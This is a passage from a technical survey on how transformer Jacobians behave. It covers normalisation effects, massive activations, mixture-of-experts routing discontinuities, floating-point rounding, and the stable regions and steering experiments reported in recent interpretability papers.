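Most measurements concern the opposite extreme. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) describes residual stream vectors that grow by orders of magnitude between the first layer and the last. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) tracked this growth during training and found that the variance of layer outputs accumulated with depth, and that the MLPs' contributions increased faster than attention's.

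This growth weakens the link between a layer's Jacobian and its input vector. In the standard design, a block adds its result to its input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a term that contains 1/r. As r grows, that term shrinks and the Jacobian's singular values move towards 1. A late block can then appear to do almost nothing, because a step of length 1 barely changes the direction of a vector of length 1,000.

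Growing gains offset some of this, because the sensitivity depends on the ratio γ/r. Srivastava and Kanan examined 16 pretrained language models from nine families and found that the gains before the MLPs also tend to increase with depth. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of the gains followed the same trajectory across layers, so changes in them mostly rescale the normalisation Jacobian as a whole. The other 1% can reorder its directions.

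Singular values are therefore hard to compare across layers or tokens when every step has length 1. Multiplying each singular value by the length of the vector at that point gives the response to a step of fixed relative size. The shrinkage is also a likely reason that methods that decode facts with an averaged Jacobian have to scale it up.

### Very large activations at the first token

The first token of a text is an extreme case. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models at the start of a text, and over 98% produced massive activations, which are a few entries in the residual stream far larger than all the rest. The same tokens rarely did so at later positions. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention layers and MLPs separately. The fourth adds these large values, and the 62nd cancels them by adding similar values with the opposite sign.

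In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained, the largest activation was 3,818. In a vector with 4,096 entries, one entry that large raises the RMS to at least about 60, so the token's tangential singular values are at least about 60 times smaller than those of a token with an RMS of 1.

A massive activation also pulls the null direction almost onto its own axis. Suppose the other entries have an RMS of 1. To first order, resetting the large entry to zero should change RMSNorm's output by about 1.1. The actual change is about 90, more than the output's own length of 64, because the division no longer shrinks the other entries sixtyfold. As with saturated attention, the Jacobian gives a tiny singular value to a direction in which a large enough step changes nearly the whole output. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) note in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*,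 citing earlier work, that removing massive activations can make a model worse.

Sometimes several entries share this effect. When McClendon and colleagues switched off large entries one at a time, removing the largest changed the token's RMS by only about 5%. The RMS multiplied by the size of the gradient that passed back through the normalisation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the 1/r law predicts. Fully trained Pythia models are closer to the one-entry example, with a few entries much larger than the rest.

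Gradients at the first token depend heavily on whether they are measured before or after the normalisation. Many later tokens attend to the first one, and their gradients add up there. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found that gradients just after the normalisation were typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Backpropagating through the normalisation divides them by the first token's large RMS, and in most layers the total gradient in the residual stream hardly changed. An attribution method can therefore give the first token a very high score just after the normalisation and an unremarkable score just before it.

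The size of these activations also depends on training choices that have little effect on how well the model predicts text. Turning off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the maximum Sun and colleagues measured from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 10.1 to 10.4. Adding another normalisation after each block cut the maximum to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. If the largest entry dominates the RMS, first-token sensitivities in these models differ by a factor of more than twenty, and we can infer very little from that difference about what the models have learned.

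### Before or after the sublayer

Where the normalisation sits decides whether a direction that one layer ignores can still affect the output. Write F for the attention layer or MLP. Most current models use pre-norm, x + F(norm(x)), while the original Transformer used post-norm, norm(x + F(x)). Their Jacobians are

pre-norm: I + J_F J_norm

post-norm: J_norm (I + J_F).

In a pre-norm block, the identity term passes on a radial change unaltered, so the change can still affect later layers. In the two-dimensional example, suppose F adds (1, 0) to x = (3, 4), giving (4, 4), which RMSNorm maps to (1, 1). If we double x to (6, 8), F receives the same normalised input and again adds (1, 0). The sum is now (7, 8), which RMSNorm maps to (0.93, 1.06). The result differs because F's output stayed the same while x doubled, so F contributes a smaller share of the sum. The radial direction therefore isn't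 a null direction of a whole pre-norm model, except just before the final normalisation.

A post-norm block immediately normalises the sum x + F(x), which removes the sum's length and, with LayerNorm, its mean. The block's Jacobian therefore has at least one singular value at or very near zero for every token. The corresponding input direction is the one that I + J_F maps to a change in only the length of the sum, so it depends on the learned weights.

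Repeated multiplication by J_norm can also shrink the whole Jacobian. Emadi proves that the part of the post-norm Jacobian that bypasses F decays exponentially with depth if γ/σ stays a fixed margin below 1, where σ is the standard deviation with ε included. Pre-norm does not guarantee this decay, although its other terms can still cancel the identity. In Emadi's short training runs, two of three post-norm models stopped improving early, and the gradients for the weights of their first 34 layers were at most 0.000007, compared with 0.04 in the last layer. The pre-norm gradients were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06. These results fit the analysis, but Emadi did not test whether γ/σ caused them.

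Some newer models normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer, a design that *Peri-LN* (2025) names and studies. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that this limits the residual stream to linear growth with depth, whereas pre-norm can allow exponential growth even with weight decay. But the extra normalisation introduces a second near-singularity. If a sublayer's output for some token is close to zero, dividing by its size makes the sublayer's contribution very sensitive to small changes in that output.

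### Null directions that come with the architecture

The clearest architectural null direction is the all-ones vector in a pre-norm model that uses LayerNorm throughout, such as GPT-2 or Pythia. If we add the same number to every entry of a token's residual stream vector, LayerNorm removes it from the input to each sublayer. The identity path carries it forward until the final LayerNorm removes it. The output stays exactly the same regardless of the number we add, the layer where we add it, or the model's weights. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Qwen, have no such direction because they don't subtract the mean.

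A Jacobian that stops at an intermediate layer maps the all-ones vector to itself, so this direction appears to have an ordinary effect of size 1 even though it cannot affect the model's output.

The radial direction just before the final normalisation is also a blind direction built into the architecture, up to a tiny correction from ε. It is the direction of the current vector (or of the centred vector, for LayerNorm), so it differs from token to token. It is no longer a blind direction if one freezes the normalisation factor before differentiating.

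Before attributing a bottom singular vector to learned insensitivity, one should check whether it aligns with either of these directions. Normalisation can account for only one or two null directions per token, so almost all of the 768 quiet directions that Noroozi and colleagues found in Gemma-2-2B, which uses RMSNorm, must have another source, most plausibly the learned weights.

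## True jumps: expert routing and rounded arithmetic

Normalisation with ε is continuous, but models in use still have two sources of discontinuity. Mixture-of-experts models switch abruptly between sub-networks, and every model computes with a limited number of digits, so its output changes in jumps instead of smoothly. If a step in the input crosses one of these jumps, shortening the step does not make the first-order prediction accurate.

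### How routing creates a jump

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Most frontier open models now use this design (Xin, *MoE Pretraining*, 2026). A router, usually a single matrix, scores every expert. In a common version, the layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, applies softmax to their scores to get weights, and returns the weighted sum of their outputs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 48 layers and picks 8 of 128 experts in each (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026).

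Suppose a layer has two experts and k = 1. One expert always returns +1 and has score x, and the other always returns −1 and has score −x. The layer then outputs +1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. The Jacobian and all higher derivatives are zero on both sides of the tie at x = 0, yet moving x from −10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁹ changes the output by 2.

The jump is usually smaller when more experts are active, because only one of them is replaced. When expert j replaces expert i, their scores are tied, so both get the same weight g and the output jumps by g(Eⱼ(x) − Eᵢ(x)), where Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output. Expert i has the lowest score of the k active experts, so g is at most 1/k, which is one eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

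### Where the boundaries lie

With a linear router, the inputs at which two given experts tie form a flat surface. These surfaces divide the input space into cells. Within each cell, the selected experts stay the same, so the layer is smooth if the experts are. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the discontinuities by order, where order n means that n + 1 experts tie at the cutoff. In three dimensions, order-1 discontinuities are walls between cells, order-2 are edges where walls meet, and order-3 are corners.

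Inputs where experts tie exactly take up no volume, but a step from a nearby input can cross a discontinuity. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that in a large ball of radius R, the fraction of the volume within a distance ε of an order-n discontinuity shrinks in proportion to (ε/R)ⁿ. Almost all inputs close to a discontinuity are therefore close to one of order 1, where one expert replaces one other.

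They also modelled a perturbation as a random walk in continuous time. With probability one, the walk eventually hits a discontinuity, and the first one it hits is a wall rather than an edge or corner. This result allows the perturbation to grow without limit, so their bound for a finite perturbation is more useful. If the noise's standard deviation in every direction equals the distance to the nearest wall, the probability that the walk has hit a wall is at least 32%. At half that noise level, it is at least about 5%.

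Jacobian directions are not random, however, and a step aimed straight at a routing boundary can reach it with a far shorter length than random noise needs. In 4,096 dimensions, random noise is about 64 times as long as its standard deviation in any one direction, so most of its length runs parallel to the boundary. For a given token, the distance to the boundary between a selected expert i and an unselected expert j is the gap between their scores divided by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are their rows in the router matrix.

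To observe a jump directly, Tran Huu and colleagues took a small image classifier with 32 experts per layer, four of them active. They searched thousands of random inputs for a boundary with a large jump, then compared the outputs on its two sides at shorter and shorter distances. The difference levelled off above zero. The difference disappeared when they kept the same weights but faded experts in gradually near the cutoff. Because the search favoured large jumps, the experiment confirms that jumps exist but does not measure their typical size.

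The Jacobian can also change abruptly at a wall, where one expert's derivatives replace another's. How much it changes depends on how similar the experts' Jacobians are. Liu (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts as Soft Clustering*, averaged each expert's Jacobian over many inputs and found cosine similarities between −0.01 and 0.015, where 1 would mean the same matrix up to scale. But the model had only eight experts and 64 dimensions, and Liu trained it to map random noise to unrelated random noise. Two unrelated random matrices of that size typically have a similarity of about ±0.016, so the result shows only that the experts learned nothing in common when their training data had no shared structure.

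In a three-layer Transformer trained on Wikipedia text, the similarities with two active experts averaged −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so some pairs aligned or opposed each other noticeably. If experts in large models are similarly unrelated, crossing a routing boundary replaces one expert's contribution to the layer's Jacobian with a quite different one. The other experts and the residual stream's identity term limit how much the full Jacobian changes.

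### How often the experts change

Xin measured how often tokens come close to switching experts in models with about 25 million parameters. A routing decision counted as a near-tie if the gap at the cutoff was less than 1% of the spread of the token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7% of decisions with 8 experts and 23% with 64 smaller experts. Xin also trained models that differed only in how their arithmetic rounded. Early in training, the decisions that differed between these models were almost exactly the near-ties. After 16 training steps, the typical gap was 380 to 700 times smaller for changed decisions than for unchanged ones.

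In a large model, rounding alone changes the choice of experts for nearly every token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how Qwen3-30B-A3B routes the same texts in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. The weights were the same, but about 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The steps used in explanations are much larger than these rounding differences, so they will almost certainly change the choice of experts too.

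Most of these crossings have little effect on the output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two systems' predictions averaged 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues forced the training system to use the experts that the other system had chosen, the divergence halved to 0.00075, so routing accounts for most of the difference between the MoE and the dense model. Large disagreements were rare in both models, but tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

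Jumps have their largest relative effect on small changes, where the smooth response is weakest. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (Lu and Ni, 2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B to eight bits, then perturbed the original weights by a quarter of that rounding error. In a smooth model, a perturbation a quarter as large should reduce the divergence sixteenfold. The divergence fell only about 2.4-fold, while the share of changed routing decisions fell from 11.7% to 6.6%. The true divergence was 4.1 times the prediction from derivatives at full size and 27 times at a quarter of the size. For the much coarser rounding to four bits, the prediction was almost right.

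The prediction was worst for the smallest perturbation, which is the reverse of what Taylor's theorem leads us to expect. Lu and Ni treat this as an observation, not a confirmed result, because the dense model they used as a control also failed their test, though for a different reason. The observation also concerns changes to weights, whereas most Jacobian explanations concern changes to activations.

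### What routing does to derivative-based explanations

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested the effect on activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced an active expert in one to three layers with an inactive one. They tried to predict how this would change the logit gap between the reference answer and its strongest competitor. Their baseline was the five-step second-order method of Zhang and Wang, which had worked well for dense models.

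The baseline's average error was 0.055 logits on Qwen and 0.122 on Gemma. Xu and colleagues repeated the interventions but made all later layers keep their original experts, while letting the weights on those experts change. The error fell to 0.00025 on Qwen and 0.0014 on Gemma, about 220 and 90 times smaller. The interventions kept more than 90% of their average effect, so almost all of the baseline's error came from later layers switching experts.

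Using twenty steps instead of five hardly helped. Along any path, the total change is

total change = integral of the slope + sum of the jumps.

Using more steps improves the estimate of the integral but does not account for the jumps. In the two-expert example, the integral is exactly 0 and the jump is 2. The same limitation applies to any method that adds up gradients along a path, even if it recomputes the routing at each point.

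Xu and colleagues estimated the jumps by recording the router scores and the outputs of experts the model had not selected, and using them to work out which experts would take over. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, this reduced the error by 60% for Qwen and 47% for Gemma. In their implementation, however, the method takes more compute than running the interventions.

The jumps matter less if one only wants to find the strongest interventions. Among 32 combinations of replacements, the five picked by the baseline included 63% of the true top five on Qwen and 78% on Gemma. Their total effect was 84% of the largest possible for any five on Qwen, and 94% on Gemma. A derivative can therefore still identify most of the important components of an MoE model, even if it gets the size of individual effects wrong.

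*RARE* (2026) removes every part of a steering vector that would alter the router's scores in the layer where the vector is added, so that layer uses exactly the same experts. With 128 experts, this removes at most 128 of the thousands of available dimensions. Later layers still receive a changed input and may switch experts. A Jacobian computed in the usual way describes the model with its choice of experts held fixed in every layer, so anyone who uses it to explain a finite step should check whether that choice changed.

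### Finite precision as a staircase

Dense models have no routing, but they still jump because of rounding. Float32, the usual 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to one of them returns the same number. A model that receives the same numbers and does the same arithmetic returns the same output. The computed model is therefore flat almost everywhere as a function of its input, and jumps where an input entry rounds to a different number.

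Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, examined this staircase in Llama-3.1-8B, which is dense, and GPT-OSS-20B. They moved an input embedding a distance t along a unit direction, recorded the change in the final residual stream vector at the last position, and divided its length by t. In an ideal smooth model, this ratio approaches ‖Jv‖ as t shrinks. Instead, they found three regimes:

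- For the smallest steps, the output is constant to the last bit.
- For somewhat larger steps, rounding errors dominate. The authors call this regime chaotic.
- For larger steps still, the effect of the input change outweighs the rounding errors.

At a step of 0.1, directions with larger singular values generally produced larger changes, as the Jacobian predicts. But at a step of 10⁻¹⁰, top and bottom singular vectors, single coordinates and a random direction all produced similar growth through the layers.

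They also moved along a sensitive direction in a series of tiny steps and computed the slope between each point and the next:

| Model | Prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest change in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests | 0 | 3.8 million | 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 0 | 8.8 million | 0.015 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful requests | 0 | 0.68 million | 0.0003 |
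| GPT-OSS-20B | Factual questions | 0 | 0.26 million | 0.0003 |

The median slope is zero because most steps didn't change the output. The few steps that crossed a jump had enormous slopes because a small change was divided by a far smaller step. Averaging the lengths of the changes also makes jumps back and forth add up when they should cancel. The means in the millions therefore reflect jitter, and the last column shows how little the output moved overall.

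Budzinskiy and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and average errors when they simulated rounding in random 40-layer Transformers. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, while the median stayed orders of magnitude lower.

The GPT-OSS results may mix jumps from routing with jumps from rounding, because the model is a mixture of experts that activates 4 of 32 experts in each layer. Islam and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also tested GPT-OSS on different hardware from Llama and on only 10 prompts per dataset, compared with 100 for Llama, so its lower slopes do not show that routing makes a model more stable.

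For the prompt "The capital of France is", Llama's largest singular value was σ₁ = 615 and its smallest was σ₄₀₉₆ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹. Islam and colleagues measured how far they could move along each of the 4,096 singular vectors before any bit of the output changed. The distance averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ and hardly depended on the singular value. Without rounding, moving that far along v₄₀₉₆ would change the output by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is far too little to matter in float32, so the observed change came entirely from rounding.

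The smallest singular values are hard to trust because standard float32 routines return singular values with an absolute error of around σ₁ × 2⁻²⁴, which is 0.00004 here. A value of 3 × 10⁻⁹, or even one a thousand times larger, is indistinguishable from zero unless the Jacobian and its decomposition are computed in higher precision.

Rounding plateaus are tiny compared with the steps that explanations use. The closest states that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Mistral-7B were 0.012 apart, over a hundred million times the width of a plateau in Llama. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. If the plateaus widened in proportion to the rounding error, they would be about 6 × 10⁻⁶ wide, still far below 0.012. The stable regions found in trained models are much larger, and rounding doesn't cause them.

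Rounding can still change which token a model writes when two candidates are almost equally likely. Islam and colleagues constructed such a case and changed the embedding by at most about 10⁻⁸ in two directions at a time. On a fine grid of these changes, about 16% of neighbouring pairs of points had different top tokens, even when one of the directions was v₄₀₉₆. Such changes are much less likely on ordinary prompts, where the top token led by 0.5 to 1 logit on average.

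Rounding also limits how small an effect one can detect. When Lu and Ni ran Qwen3-8B in bf16 with different orders of addition, the outputs diverged by 0.17 to 0.22 nats per sequence of 768 tokens. An intervention whose effect is smaller than this is indistinguishable from rounding noise unless both runs add their numbers in the same order.

### Why automatic differentiation ignores the stairs

The true derivative of a staircase is zero almost everywhere, but software returns Jacobians with singular values in the hundreds. Automatic differentiation, the method behind nearly all computed gradients, uses a derivative formula for each operation, such as cos x for sin x, rather than comparing two outputs. It evaluates these formulas at the rounded values and combines them with the chain rule. This in effect treats each rounding as if it had a slope of 1, so the result is the slope of the unrounded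 function plus some rounding error.

Automatic differentiation also ignores the jumps in expert routing, because it treats the set of selected experts as constant. We want this for rounding, because those jumps add up to the slope of the ideal function, which automatic differentiation already returns. But routing jumps are part of the ideal function and cause changes that its slope doesn't include, so ignoring them misses a real effect.

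Islam and colleagues showed that the ideal slope can be recovered from the staircase. Along v₁, a single measurement with a very small step gave a slope above 900, although the singular value was 615. When they repeated the measurement with tiny random shifts of the input and averaged the outputs, the estimate fell to about 600 after ten repetitions and stayed close to that with a hundred or more.

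Automatic differentiation usually returns the ideal slope, but not always. *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) gives the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x and so has slope 1. At x = 0 the software returns 0, because by convention it uses 0 as the slope of ReLU there. Models with smooth activations avoid this problem. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (2026) proves that one can construct networks whose computed gradients are unrelated to their computed outputs. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces such networks.

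### Choosing a step for finite differences

The usual check on a computed Jacobian is to compare Jv with the finite difference (f(h + tv) − f(h))/t. The finite difference becomes inaccurate if t is so large that the function curves noticeably between the two points, or so small that dividing by t magnifies rounding errors.

Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, bound the error from rounding a function's input and output. In float32 it is at most about 2⁻²⁴(K‖h‖ + ‖f(h)‖), where K is the Lipschitz constant. Rounding inside the model adds to this. Call the total error of one evaluation η. The finite difference uses two evaluations, so its error is at most

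2η/t + Lt/2,

where L again bounds the second derivative. The bound is smallest at t = 2√(η/L). For L = 1 and η = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸, it behaves as follows:

| Step t | Error from rounding | Error from curvature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.05 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.0000005 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,200 | 0.00000000005 |

The best step is near 0.0005, and a step of 10⁻¹⁰ is useless. In bf16, with η = 2⁻⁸, the best step in this example is 0.125 and the error bound is also 0.125, so the check can catch only large errors. The check should run in float32 or float64 even if the model normally runs in bf16.

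Dividing the difference between f(h + tv) and f(h − tv) by 2t cancels the main curvature error. In the float32 example, if the third derivative is also at most 1, this allows a larger step of about 0.006 and reduces the error bound from 0.0005 to about 0.00002.

In practice L and η are unknown, so it is best to try steps over several orders of magnitude and look for a range in which the estimates agree. For an MoE model, the selection of experts should stay fixed during this check. Otherwise even a well-chosen step may cross a routing boundary, and the jump divided by t will look like an error in the Jacobian.

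### When the backward pass becomes unstable

Automatic differentiation avoids dividing by a tiny step, but it still has rounding errors. The backward pass starts with a gradient at the output and multiplies it by each layer's transposed Jacobian, from the last layer to the first. In bf16, every multiplication adds error, which the remaining layers can amplify.

Lu and Ni compared bf16 and float32 gradients for Qwen3-8B on 1,280 texts. They squared the gradients, weighted them by the size of a rounding perturbation and added them up for each text. The two formats agreed almost exactly for most texts, but the bf16 result was more than ten times too large for a handful and over 1,200 times too large for one. Those few texts made an average over 512 texts about four times too large.

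They traced the error through the layers for four of the affected texts. Near the output, the error in the gradient was 2% to 13% of the gradient's length. By the second layer from the input, it was 14 to 117 times that length, so the computed gradient there was almost pure noise. Most of the error began with a sudden increase at layer 15 of 36, and it then grew by 7% to 23% with each layer closer to the input. Two unaffected texts showed similar steady growth but no sudden increase.

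Running the backward pass through layers 0 to 15 in float32 cut the final error by more than 98%. Using float32 only for the upper layers barely helped. The problem also varies by model. It occurred on 0.2% to 0.4% of texts with Qwen3-4B, while with OLMo-2-7B the error never exceeded a factor of about six on any text.

A gradient at an early layer is a weighted combination of the rows of a Jacobian, so these errors also affect Jacobians computed in bf16. They are rare enough to miss when testing a few prompts. But averaging JᵀJ over many texts squares the errors, so a single failed backward pass can determine the average's leading directions. Comparing the size of each text's Jacobian in bf16 and float32 exposes such failures before they enter the average.

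## Stable regions and steep boundaries in trained models

The learned weights of a trained Transformer produce flat stretches far wider than those caused by rounding. These stretches cover a large part of the distance between the internal states of two different texts. In the short gap between two stretches, the output changes from one text's output to the other's. The Jacobian is therefore small over most of the path between the two states and very large in the gap.

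### The interpolation experiment

Researchers usually find these stretches by moving gradually from one natural state to another. Take two prompts that share every token but the last, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". Run the model on each and record the residual stream vector (the activation) at the last position after the first layer. Call the two vectors A and B. Then run the first prompt again several dozen times, replacing A with

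A + α(B − A)

for values of α between 0 and 1, and measure how far the final residual stream vector moves from its original value.

If the remaining layers were linear, this distance would grow in proportion to α. In many trained models, it instead stays near zero at first, rises steeply somewhere along the path and then levels off. The flat parts are activation plateaus, and each is a one-dimensional slice through a stable region.

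The two prompts share their earlier tokens, so α = 1 reproduces the second prompt exactly. This does not hold for unrelated prompts, because B is then in the first prompt's context.

### Early measurements

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported plateaus in the smallest GPT-2 model. They took activations from real texts and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The predicted probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

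They also found that a step towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than a step in a random direction. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because follow-up work suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain most of the difference.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tried to build more realistic artificial activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Real activations still had the flattest plateaus. Choosing dictionary directions that were active about as often as the originals, and that had similar angles between them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The plateaus therefore depend on finer structure that neither the covariance nor a plausible mix of dictionary directions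 captures.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) was the first study across several models. It covered OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, they measured how far the output moved at 50 values of α and divided each distance by the distance at α = 1. A linear response then has a slope of 1 throughout, and the steepest slope on each curve measures how sharp the boundary is.

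The median steepest slope increased with model size in both families. It also increased during training, levelling off earlier in the smaller OLMo model. Before training, the curves were nearly straight. With 50 points, the method cannot measure slopes much above 49, so it cannot distinguish a very steep change from a true jump. For dense models like these, the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues rules out true jumps in exact arithmetic.

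Janiak and colleagues also linked the regions to meaning. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the two "house" prompts gave a plateau, a sharp rise and another plateau. A pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave an almost straight line, which they took as a sign that similar texts share a region. They illustrated this with six hand-written pairs, and a larger analysis of prompt pairs gave similar results. The contrast was weaker in the bigger Qwen2 models, perhaps because they distinguish similar prompts more finely. Because each curve is divided by its final distance, it also doesn't show whether the total change was small, as it should be for two states in one stable region.

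Stable regions are much larger than the cells in which every MLP unit keeps the same sign. An interpolation between dissimilar prompts typically crossed one steep boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone switched sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain why Gemma differed.

### How feed-forward layers build a boundary

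In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They varied the layer where they interpolated and the layer where they read the result. With more layers between the two, the plateaus were flatter and the boundary was steeper. Early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones, but no single layer was responsible.

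To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, one experiment replaced the output of one or the other, in every layer, with its average over the whole interpolation. Freezing attention this way had little effect on the curves. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, even though attention could still vary.

Saturated attention could still produce plateaus in principle. The experiment limited attention's role because it changed only the last position, leaving the keys and values of all earlier tokens fixed. Interpolating at an earlier position might involve attention more.

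Shinkle and Heimersheim then computed the Jacobian of each MLP along the path. Its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) peaked at the boundary in layer after layer. The effects of these peaks multiply across layers. A layer that stretches distances slightly in the middle of the path and less elsewhere pushes states towards the two ends, and the next layer does the same to that layer's output.

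A toy calculation shows how quickly this compounds. Let x be the position between the two states, from 0 to 1, and let every layer map x to

x − 0.2 sin(2πx)/(2π).

The slope of this map is 0.8 at both ends and 1.2 in the middle, so a single layer is only mildly nonlinear. After 20 layers, the slope is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012 at the ends and 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 in the middle. A state that starts 40% of the way along finishes at 1.5%, and one that starts at 60% finishes at 98.5%.

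Image classifiers develop a similar pattern. *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries* (Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a network expands small volumes of its input space. This expansion is the product of the Jacobian's singular values when none of them is zero. In very wide single-layer networks with random weights, it depends only on an input's distance from the origin. Training on classification tasks concentrated the expansion along the boundaries between classes. Training a language model to choose between next tokens may have a similar effect, although the model has no short list of classes.

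### Circular probes

A straight path between two activations passes through shorter vectors than either end, and normalisation makes a shorter vector more sensitive. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, avoided this by moving activations around circles. For an activation x with unit direction x̂, and a perpendicular unit direction u, their path is

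γ(θ) = ‖x‖(x̂ cos θ + u sin θ).

They passed every point on the circle through one or more layers and recorded how fast the output moved as θ changed. By the chain rule, this speed is ‖x‖ · ‖Jt‖, where J is the Jacobian at that point and t is the unit direction of travel. A speed profile is therefore a series of Jacobian measurements along a path, each scaled by the length of the activation. A basin is a stretch of low speed with higher speed on both sides.

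Finlayson and colleagues ran experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In many of these, they removed all earlier text except the marker that starts a sequence, which isolates the MLPs but makes the setting less natural. They compared activations from real text with two demanding kinds of synthetic activation. "Gaussian" activations were drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. "Shuffled" activations combined entries from different real activations, which preserves the distribution of each entry but not the relationships between entries.

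Speed measured across several layers distinguished real activations from synthetic ones when the circle passed through two activations. Two real activations usually had a barrier of high speed between them, while two synthetic ones usually shared a basin. Speed around a single activation did not distinguish them, because both kinds lay in basins.

For each pair of activations, they found the lowest point of the basin around each one and measured the height of the barrier between those points, counting it as zero if both activations shared a basin. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The results ranged from 0.938, for Gaussian activations in Qwen, to 0.996, for shuffled activations in OLMo.

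The result makes it hard to attribute the barriers to general properties of the layers, because the real and synthetic activations had the same mean and covariance and passed through the same layers. However, the real pairs came from random positions in random documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts.

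Layers generally made real activations slightly longer, and in many layers these activations sat on a small local peak of growth inside a wider low-growth region. Gaussian and shuffled activations were usually outside this peak and often shrank. At the best layer of each model, growth alone distinguished real from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, but in one late layer of Qwen it did no better than chance.

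As synthetic activations passed through Llama, their growth gradually approached that of real activations. This is more direct evidence of correction than a basin in the speed profile, because low speed shows only that differences grow less there than in the surroundings, not that they shrink. The evidence is still limited, since two vectors can grow at the same rate and otherwise have little in common.

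### A test with language steering

If each basin corresponds to a kind of output, pushing an activation into a different basin should change what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by steering from English to Chinese. They averaged the layer-16 activations for Wikipedia articles in each language and used the difference between the two averages as the steering direction. A map that also included a Greek direction showed three basins, one per language, with English the largest. Activations in the first basin along the Chinese direction led to English tokens, and activations in the second led to Chinese tokens.

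A push of fixed strength can stop short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it. The adaptive method computes a speed profile for each activation and pushes the activation to the lowest point of the neighbouring basin, up to a maximum strength. If the profile shows a second basin only in the opposite direction, the activation is usually Chinese already, and the method does not push it. If the profile shows no second basin, which happened in under 0.5% of cases, the method uses a fixed strength.

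The comparison used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The fixed strength was tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations. The "oracle" uses the best strength found for each test activation, which gives an upper limit for this direction. The table shows how often the model's top choice was in the wrong or the right script. The remaining choices, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

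| Method | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, other web | Chinese, other web |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 17.2% | 59.2% | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.2% | 68.1% | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 77.9% |
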